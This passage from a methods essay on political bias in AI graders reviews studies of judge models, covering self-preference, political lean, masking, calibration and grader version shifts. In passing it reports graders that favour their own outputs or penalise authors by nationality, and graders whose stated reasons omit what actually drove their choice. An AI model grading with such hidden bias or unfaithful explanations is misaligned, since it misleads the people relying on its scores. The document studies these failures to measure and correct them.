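They rejected Command A, partly for this reason, and chose Gemini. But the comparison doesn't account for how strict each grader is in general. Over all the pairs, Gemini was between 5.7 and 11.3 points stricter than the average of the other two graders, yet on its own texts it was only 0.45 points stricter. That could be self-preference or a ceiling effect, since Gemini's texts scored 99.6% in the main run, which left a strict grader almost nothing to mark down. Gemini also gave Mistral Large's texts 98.8%, so it can give high scores to other companies' models too. If Command A is equally lenient toward every model, general leniency could explain at most about 5.7 of the 12.9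 points.

### Graders with different politics

A result is more convincing when graders that lean in opposite directions both find it. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) chose their graders with this in mind for *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, which compares articles about 1,394 members of government in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's Grok writes. The graders were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5, which come from three continents and had shown different political tendencies in earlier studies. Each rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favor).

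The graders differed enormously in strictness. Claude called 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%. Still, all four found more bias in Grokipedia:

| Grader | Average size of bias, Grokipedia | Average size of bias, Wikipedia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Grok | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Vlahos and colleagues emphasize that even Grok rated Grokipedia as less neutral. This is good evidence against a strong preference for its own writing, but not against a mild one. Grok's ratings showed the smallest gap, and general leniency doesn't explain this, because DeepSeek's ratings showed less bias overall than Grok's but a gap nearly twice as large.

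Their main political result is also partly protected from grader bias. For each politician and grader, they subtracted the rating of the Grokipedia article from that of the Wikipedia article, then related the difference to the expert-coded ideology of the politician's party. Grokipedia was more favorable than Wikipedia to politicians of the economic right. If a grader considers any article about such politicians too favorable, the subtraction cancels that effect. It does not cancel the grader's reaction to wording that only one encyclopedia uses.

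The separate results for each encyclopedia don't have this protection. The regression behind them corrects for each grader's overall severity but estimates only one average effect of ideology across all four graders. A term for each combination of grader and ideology, like the target terms in a rater model, would show whether Claude and Grok rate right-wing politicians differently. Vlahos and colleagues also had no human ratings, which they name as a limitation.

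A grader's political answers are an imperfect guide to how it grades. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used Grok 4.1 as its rightmost grader, GPT-4.1 mini as its leftmost and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a fairly central one, based on positions from the paper's own early experiments. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that this choice was somewhat circular, because graders had assigned those positions. The three graders agreed very closely, with a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.84 and 0.91. A model's politics may barely affect its grading, or the three graders may not have been very different to begin with.

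### Controls of known balance

Khetan and Khetan also came closest to the method at the start of this section. In their benchmark, eight models play a person in 20 situations, such as a dispute over unionizing at work. The graders score five traits that count as left-wing and five that count as right-wing, each from 0 to 20, and a formula combines the scores into a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). To check the graders, the researchers submitted one clearly left-leaning response, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. Their average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5, respectively.

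The graders can tell left from right, but they scored a balanced response 15.5 points to the left when it should have scored zero. Seven of the eight models averaged between 24.8 and 38.6 points to the left, and Grok averaged −7.8. If we subtract 15.5 from every score, the seven fall to between 9.3 and 23.1, and Grok moves to −23.3. This correction makes Grok, which had looked like the most neutral model, the furthest from the center.

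The correction is doubtful. If the left and right controls are equally extreme, the center of the scale should be halfway between them, at −6.1, which would mean the graders lean slightly to the right. The controls therefore give two estimates of the graders' asymmetry with opposite signs. Either the controls weren't equally extreme or the graders' lean isn't constant, and three responses are too few to tell which.

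The scoring formula could also produce most of the 15.5 points without any lean in the graders. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one. Suppose a balanced response gets 18 for nuance, 4 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else. The formula subtracts 10 from each score and multiplies by the trait's weight, which gives

(8 × 0.875) + (−6 × −1.0) = 13.

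A perfectly fair grader would therefore place this response 13 points to the left. A tester needs to subtract the asymmetry of the whole procedure, including the rubric, and control responses measure it. But replacing the graders would not fix a problem that comes from the rubric.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different kind of control. The evaluation has about 500 questions, one for each of five political slants on 100 topics, from a "liberal charged" version to a "conservative charged" one. GPT-5 in its thinking mode graded the answers on five kinds of bias:

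- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as its own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the two older models in the test, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones.

To validate the grader, OpenAI wrote reference responses meant to show ideal objectivity. While refining the grading instructions, it compared the grader's scores for these responses with the scores they should have received. Even the reference responses did not score zero, so a score slightly above zero isn't necessarily evidence of bias. But the reference responses are weaker evidence about the grader than an independent control would be, because OpenAI wrote them to its own standard and used them to develop the instructions. The grader's agreement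 with them therefore partly shows that the instructions match that standard.

OpenAI found that charged liberal questions made models less objective than charged conservative ones, and the reference responses could help show how much of that gap comes from the models. With invented numbers, suppose a model scores 0.12 on the liberal questions and 0.08 on the conservative ones, while the reference responses score 0.05 and 0.02. The reference responses are supposed to be equally objective on both, so 0.03 of the model's 0.04 gap would come from the grader or the reference responses, and only 0.01 from the model.

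OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure depends heavily on how few responses are political. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### Hidden names and human raters

*Poli-Bias*, the study of countries in conflict, checked its grader most thoroughly. Each pair describes the same invented attack, with the aggressor and the target swapped. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, compared a model's two responses and scored from 0 to 15 how unevenly they treated the countries.

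The team included a placebo that only reworded the first line of the prompt. For pairs of countries in conflict or tension, the placebo pairs averaged 2.54, while pairs with the countries swapped averaged 3.78. About two-thirds of the swapped pairs' score therefore had nothing to do with the countries. Even two harmless versions of a long legal analysis differ somewhat, and the grader counts some of those differences.

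GLM-4.7, used as a second grader, scored every model between 1.5 and 2.2 points higher than Claude did but ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93). The two graders' scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Scores also depended on the order of the two responses. Claude gave the same total in both orders for only 44% of pairs, so the team averaged the results from both orders.

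Two students then scored 50 pairs without seeing the graders' scores. The students' weighted kappa with each other was 0.75, compared with 0.50 between Claude and the students and 0.33 between GLM and the students. Half of the pairs were those on which Claude and GLM disagreed most, and the team drew the other half at random. On the random half, the students' agreement with each other was 0.81 and Claude's agreement with them was 0.69. Claude therefore agreed with the students nearly as much as they agreed with each other on typical pairs, but much less on hard ones.

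The masking test is the most relevant to directional bias. The team replaced the countries' names, capitals, leaders and well-known places with neutral labels in 1,050 pairs. Claude could still identify both countries in about 10% of the pairs from active conflicts. Masking lowered its average score by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional countries, so knowing the real countries added about 0.20 points out of 15.

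That looks negligible, but the score measures only how unevenly a model treated the two countries, not which one it favored. The direction changed much more:

| Country | Share of pairs favoring it, names visible | Share of pairs favoring it, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 78% | 50% |
| United States | 79% | 54% |
| South Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine | 82% | 72% |

For 11 of 24 countries, the share moved toward an even split when Claude couldn't see the names. This grader would have passed in an evaluation that reported only the total score, but in one that reported which country the models favored, the results would have depended on whether the grader knew the names.

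The change could reflect a lean, or Claude could have been using legitimate knowledge about the countries that the masking removed. The study can't separate these explanations. The percentages are also imprecise, since the figures for the United States come from about 30 pairs. With masking, GLM preferred one of the two placeholder labels, so the team could not use its directions.

Comparing graders with human raters can also fail to reveal a lean if the researchers report only a correlation. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three graders and three volunteers rated 100 responses from the experimental condition in which the graders agreed least, on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The average scores of the two panels had a correlation of 0.626. If the graders had placed every response further left by the same amount, this correlation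 would not change, but the average difference between the graders' and volunteers' scores would.

### High agreement with a local failure

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had six AI systems hold 7,500 conversations with scripted users who revealed different political views. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers. They agreed on whether an answer took a position in 93.9% of decisions, and their position scores correlated at 0.923. Both graders were also among the six systems tested, so Timoneda repeated the analysis with each grader alone, and nearly all the results held.

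Two of the three exceptions came from a question about guns, and the third rested on only ten answers. In the conversations about abortion, the user later asked whether people should have free access to guns and pressed for a straight answer. Across the whole study, the two graders' scores differed by three or more points on 22% of the gun-control answers that both scored (507 answers), compared with 2% of the others (299 answers).

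Under pressure, GPT and Grok often replied with a single word, and the graders received the answer without the question. On a scale from 0 (free access) to 10 (near-total restriction), GPT-5.5 scored every "Yes" as 0 and nearly every "No" as 6, while Claude scored both as 5. Averaging the two graders' scores therefore put "Yes" at 2.5 and "No" at 5.5, which hid much of the difference between opposite answers.

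This affected a finding about political treatment. Timoneda wanted to know whether a user's views on abortion would influence what the systems said about guns. The slope is the change in Grok's answer for each step from strongly anti-abortion to strongly pro-choice:

| Scoring of Grok's answers | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both graders | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.43 | below 0.001 |
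| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Average, with one-word answers rescored | 0.45 | below 0.001 |

The effect would not have been significant with Claude as the only grader, but it is easy to see in the raw answers. Grok replied "Yes" in 35% of its scorable answers to strongly anti-abortion users and never to pro-choice users. A human coder had checked the graders on 700 answers, but those came from an earlier test of one system on abortion, so the check could not have revealed a problem with grading answers about guns. Testers should calculate agreement separately for each topic and side, and read the answers wherever agreement drops.

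### Which checks each evaluation used

A dash in this table means the published account describes no such check. A grader-by-side test checks whether a grader treats the two sides differently when the responses are equally good.

| Evaluation | Second grader | Masking | Human raters | Known controls | Grader-by-side test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two | – | Agreement between people only | – | – |
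| OpenAI | – | – | – | Reference responses | – |
| Khetan and Khetan | Panel of three | – | – | Three responses | Partial, from the controls |
| *Poli-Bias* | One | Yes | Two people, 50 pairs | Fictional countries and reworded prompts | Partial, from masking |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Two | – | 12 disputes read by the team | – | – |
| Timoneda | Panel of two | – | One person, 700 answers | – | – |
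| Vlahos and colleagues | Panel of four | – | – | – | – |

Using a second grader is the most common check, probably because it is the cheapest. Almost none of the evaluations used the check in the last column, although it is the only one that directly measures the second term of the equation.

Filling this gap would take little new work. Anthropic has published its grading prompts, so anyone can run the same grader on control pairs and count how often it picks each side. The hard part is getting good control pairs. Model-written pairs, like those in Fulay's study of reward models, would need ratings from people on both sides. The tester would also need placebo pairs and a planted bias.

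## Explaining, correcting and rechecking a lean

Suppose a grader scores left-leaning essays 0.3 points higher than right-leaning ones, and the confidence interval excludes zero. The right correction depends on whether the lean is really that large, what causes it and whether it is unfair, and the tester doesn't yet know any of these.

### Confirming and locating the lean

The first step is to repeat the test on fresh pairs, because statistically significant estimates tend to be exaggerated. If a grader's true lean is 0.2 points and the standard error is 0.1, the estimate will be significant only about half of the time, and the significant estimates will average 0.28. The second set of pairs should therefore be large enough to detect a lean smaller than the first estimate. Different writers should write the new pairs, while the grader, prompt and analysis stay the same.

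The tester can then check which topics and criteria the lean comes from. An average of 0.2 over 20 topics could come from a lean of 2.0 on one topic and about 0.1 on the others. On a five-criterion rubric, it could come from a full point on one criterion or 0.2 points on each. Twenty topics and five criteria give 100 combinations to check, and some could show a lean by chance, so a pattern found in the first set of pairs needs to appear in the second set too.

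If the essays name a party, masking the name shows whether it affects the scores. In *Poli-Bias*, masking the countries changed the scores only slightly. The tester should compare the lean's direction and size with and without the name.

The wording of the grading prompt may also contribute. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* gives a good example of how to vary it. It misspelled, re-spaced and reworded the prompts, used the same variations for every grader, and put the misspellings in the five words that received the most attention from a small language model. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, about 5% of the pairs of graders swapped places in the ranking from harsh to lenient for the Portuguese essays, and about 22% did for the English essays. If a lean appears under only one wording, changing the prompt may be enough to remove it.

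Finally, people from both political sides should read the flagged pairs, mixed with unflagged ones and without the grader's scores. The unflagged pairs provide a baseline, since reviewers looking for faults will find some in those too. If reviewers find that one essay is weaker in 30% of the flagged pairs and 28% of the unflagged ones, badly matched pairs don't explain the lean. If the figures are 60% and 28%, many of the lower-scored essays in the flagged pairs probably deserved their scores. Where left-leaning and right-leaning reviewers disagree, the rubric may not define clearly what counts as a good argument.

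### When unequal scoring is unfair

A flag shows unequal functioning. As with the breast cancer question on the nursing exam, the difference is unfair only if it is unrelated to what the score should measure.

Suppose right-leaning essays lose points on the criterion "cites official statistics". The government may publish figures on current rents but none on homes that builders decided not to build, so essays against a rent cap have fewer statistics to cite. The grader has applied the rubric correctly, and a different grader would give the same result. The criterion is fair if the score is meant to measure the use of official data. If the score is meant to measure strength of argument, the criterion puts one side at a disadvantage, and the remedy is to rewrite it.

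### Why the grader's own explanation is weak evidence

A grader's explanation for a lower score may leave out the real cause. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two responses and give a short reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and added labels stating who had written each response or when.

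When the first answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. With the dates swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the second as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini's shifts were smaller on average, but larger than GPT-4o's in half of the comparisons both models made. Some of the effects amount to only three or four pairs in 100.

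The models' reasons cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. Mentions of the labels were rare according to the paper's abstract, but the rate in its results is exactly zero. The prompt listed the verdict before the reason, so the models had probably chosen before they wrote their reasons.

These are older models, and some graders do name the cause. In the study by Germani and Spitale, DeepSeek Reasoner gave the author's nationality as its reason for a score of 0%. An explanation that mentions the target is therefore a useful lead, but the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that the target didn't affect the score. The tester can check a stated reason against the other essay in the pair. If both essays cite two sources and the grader criticizes only one for thin evidence, thin evidence can't explain the gap in scores.

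### Masking, instructions and separate calls

When the target shouldn't affect the score, masking it is the simplest correction. But masking removes information the grader may need, for example to check a claim about a named council, and it can't correct a lean toward a position.

Telling the grader to be fair is even easier, but may not work. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, style or informal language. Both still took points off the rewritten essays:

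| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama | Points lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of 12 comparisons was significant. Style may influence graders less when an answer is clearly right or wrong.

Jadhav and colleagues didn't test a prompt without the instructions, so the instructions may have reduced an even larger penalty. They also relied on their own judgment that the rewritten essays had the same content, and slang may make an argument less precise. Both models are well behind current ones. Still, a tester can't assume an instruction has worked. An instruction can also do harm by making the grader give nearly every essay the same score, so the tester should check that the grader still detects planted flaws.

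A correction that works for one grader may not work for another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine corrections on five models. One correction, which combined a detailed rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both presentation orders, raised agreement with human choices by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but produced no significant gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. The direction of length bias also differed between models. Given two responses with the same content, Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer one 44 points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one 12 points more often. An instruction to prefer concise answers might therefore reduce Llama's bias but worsen Claude's.

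Scoring each criterion in its own call helps when halo spreads a lean from one criterion to the rest. In Sunkavalli's test, it reduced halo for five of six graders. But it multiplies the number of calls and can change a grader's severity, as happened with MiniMax in the hate-speech study. It also doesn't remove a lean the grader has on every criterion.

### Mixed panels

When a panel averages its graders' scores, its lean is the average of their leans. If three graders favor the left by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 points, the panel favors it by 0.2 points, twice as much as two of its members do.

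Research on panels seems to conflict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining two graders was enough to reduce bias, and that going beyond three helped only a little more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found almost no benefit from a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes was

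k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2,

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. On one dataset, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy there was 72.0%, against 71.8% for the best single model. On another dataset, the panel reached 77.7% and the best model 84.2%.

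Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared panels with the average single grader, while Kohli compared them with the best one. So a panel is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which grader is best, but it may do worse than a grader that has passed a good test. It also can't remove a lean that all its members share.

Replacing one member can also change a panel's verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found preferences linked to model family in all four families it tested. Polling one model repeatedly is even less useful than mixing models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a majority vote over five runs raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%. To correct a lean, the tester should measure each candidate grader's lean by topic and combine graders whose leans oppose each other on the same topics.

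### Subtracting an estimated lean

If a grader favors the left by an average of 0.2 points, the developer could subtract 0.2 from every left-leaning essay's score. This works well only if the lean is about the same everywhere. Suppose it is 0 on ten topics and 0.4 on ten others:

| | Lean before | Lean after subtracting 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten topics where the grader is fair | 0 | −0.2 |
| Ten topics where it favors the left | +0.4 | +0.2 |
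| Average lean | +0.2 | 0 |
| Average size of the error | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average lean is gone, but the average error is as large as before. The grader now favors the right on ten topics where it had been fair, and all 20 topics have a lean at the threshold for an important lean in the rent-cap hypothesis.

A separate offset for each topic would solve this if the tester could estimate the offsets accurately. With ten pairs per topic and a standard deviation of 1 point, each estimate has a standard error of 0.32, which is larger than the average lean of 0.2. As a compromise, the tester can move each estimate toward the overall average, moving noisier estimates further. In this example, the true leans have a variance of 0.04 and the estimates have an error variance of 0.10, so the tester keeps 0.04/0.14, or 28.6%, of each topic's distance from the average. A topic with a measured lean of 0.6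 gets an offset of 0.2 + 0.286 × 0.4, or about 0.31.

To apply any such offset, the developer must know which side each response takes, and mislabeled responses will get the wrong correction. The offset also openly adjusts scores by political side, which some users will consider unfair even if it makes the scores more accurate.

An offset that corrects average scores may not correct pass rates. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) studied 33 grader setups that rated AI output on workplace tasks. People with experience in the occupations found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the setups passed between 3.0% and 97.9%. After calibration removed nearly all of the average error in the scores, the share above the pass mark was still wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the chance of passing directly reduced that error to 0.1 points or less. However, giving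 every response the same chance of passing did about as well, so a correct overall pass rate doesn't show that the right responses pass. A developer who reports pass rates should estimate the correction on pass rates, then check on fresh pairs that it works and that good essays still pass more often than weak ones.

### A guarantee that limits measured bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a correction with a mathematical guarantee. They make changes that shouldn't affect the scores, such as reformatting a response, and measure how far the scores move. They then pull all scores toward a central value and add random noise, so that

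P(change in the scores > τ) ≤ δ.

Here τ is the largest change the user will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the processed scores of four graders still correlated with the original rankings at between .61 and .99.

The guarantee comes mainly from shrinking the scores, since the theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum. In its standard form, the theorem requires the typical change to be below τ√(δ/2), which is about 0.035 points with these settings. If reformatting typically moves a score by 0.35 points, the scores have to shrink to about a tenth of their original spread. A lean of 0.2 points then shrinks to 0.02, and a real difference of 0.5 points shrinks to 0.05. The lean is still 40% as large as the real difference, and the noise averages out over many essays. The method can therefore limit how far a measured bias moves a score,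 but it doesn't make a comparison between two sides fairer.

The guarantee also applies only to a fixed batch of responses, and only to biases that the tester has measured or whose effects are no larger than those of the measured biases. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the resulting scores are accurate.

### What calibration fixed in essay graders

Sunkavalli tested calibration on real graders. The study concerns severity rather than political lean, but the same limits apply. It used 12 models from four providers, including five pairs of older and newer models. Eleven of the models graded 1,400 English essays in addition to the 977 Portuguese ones. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data, and all the grading cost about $460.

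On the English essays, the AI graders differed in severity far more than the human scorers did. Two trained people scored each essay, and their averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the AI graders' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale. Severity also depended on the form of the rubric. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted graders' scores by anywhere from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

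Two of the study's predictions failed. Correcting for severity didn't change the ranking of graders by agreement with people any more than chance would. Sunkavalli also expected new versions of a grader to change severity without changing agreement, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five version pairs.

To calibrate a grader, Sunkavalli compared its scores with human scores on a small set of anchor essays and corrected the rest accordingly. The average results on new Portuguese essays were:

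| Correction | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference, 10 anchor essays | 167 |
| The same, 30 anchor essays | 162 |
| The same, 100 anchor essays | 160 |
| Also adjust the spread of the scores, 100 anchor essays | 154 |

Ten essays provided most of the gain, and adding more helped little. The remaining disagreement was mainly about particular essays, and a constant cannot correct that. Some of it may be error in the human scores, because the Portuguese essays had only one score each.

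The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Calibration with 100 anchor essays changed these figures to 10% and 16%, so the model's decision was still wrong for about a quarter of the essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 graders should make such decisions alone, even after calibration.

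### New versions of a grader

Replacing a model with its successor changed severity in all five comparisons:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

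A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points even though their writing hadn't changed. Recalibrating the new version on 100 essays reduced this false drop to almost zero on average, with a typical error of about 7 points in any one case. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study, and Sunkavalli found out when a routine check with 12 fixed essays failed.

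Sunkavalli also tested a monitor that grades the same 20 essays with both versions and compares the scores essay by essay. It had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions required about 100 essays.

Detecting a change in lean takes more essays than detecting a change in severity, because lean is measured by the gap between two essays' scores. Suppose the change in an essay's score between versions of the grader typically differs from the average change by 50 points out of 1,000. Detecting a 20-point change in severity, or 0.2 on a 10-point scale, then takes about 50 essays. If the changes in the two essays of a pair are independent, detecting a 20-point change in lean takes about 100 pairs, or 200 essays. A 20-essay check would miss most changes of that size.

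Newer versions aren't reliably better either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested upgrades within two model families on four datasets. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighboring versions showed a significant gain in accuracy after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 models, and none of the nine MiniMax comparisons showed a significant gain. The paper didn't measure political leans, but larger reward models leaned further left than smaller ones in Fulay's study, so there is little reason to expect an upgrade to remove a lean.

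*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes three ways a new version of a grader can differ from the old one, and a remedy for each. If all scores move by a similar amount, calibration is enough. If the ranking of responses changes, the developer has to rescore the old responses with the new version or keep the old grader. If the new version no longer distinguishes between responses, the developer shouldn't use it.

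Two examples show how an upgrade could mislead someone who tracks a grader's lean. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score. A grader like that would show almost no lean on matched pairs, so the developer might think the upgrade had fixed the lean. Google's Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. If one side's responses are weaker on average, this change widens the gap between the sides' scores even if the grader has no lean.

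Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems with about 200 calls before switching. They set the check's limits after seeing much of their data, but the check also gave sensible results on two later upgrades. Mistral's scores did not collapse in the same way on code reviews, so the check should use the kind of text that the grader will score.

### When to rerun the test

The tester should rerun the full test whenever any part of the frozen grader changes, and run a new test for new topics or new kinds of responses. Every correction also needs a new test, on pairs that weren't used to design it. If developers train a model on the grader's scores, the model's responses may drift toward whatever the grader overrates, and the old pairs will no longer resemble them.

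A provider can change a hosted model without notice, so testers should regrade a fixed set of pairs on a schedule. They should run the full test if the lean changes by more than it varies between repeated gradings by the same model version.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to tell a lean from an error in the procedure. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports an experiment in which letting two graders debate appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. The team couldn't attribute the gain to the debate, because the software had counted unreadable first replies as votes for response A and nobody had recorded how often this happened.

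A report on a lean should cover the following, shown here with an invented example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Construct | Strength of argument, taking the stated facts as true |
| Pairs | 400 pairs on 40 topics by writers from both sides; 31 earlier pairs failed the checks, 17 because the right-leaning essay was weaker |
| Controls | Placebo pairs differ by 0.02 points; the analysis recovers a planted lean of 0.20 as 0.19; scores fall when the best argument is missing |
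| Grader | Exact model version, dates, full prompt and rubric, settings, and the number of refusals and unreadable replies on each side |
| Signed effect | Left minus right: +0.21 points, 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.34, clustered by topic |
| Smallest detectable lean | 0.19 points with 80% power |
| Anchors | Blind ratings from equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning people, reported separately |
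| Corrections | Rewrote one criterion; the lean on 400 fresh pairs is +0.06, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.19 |
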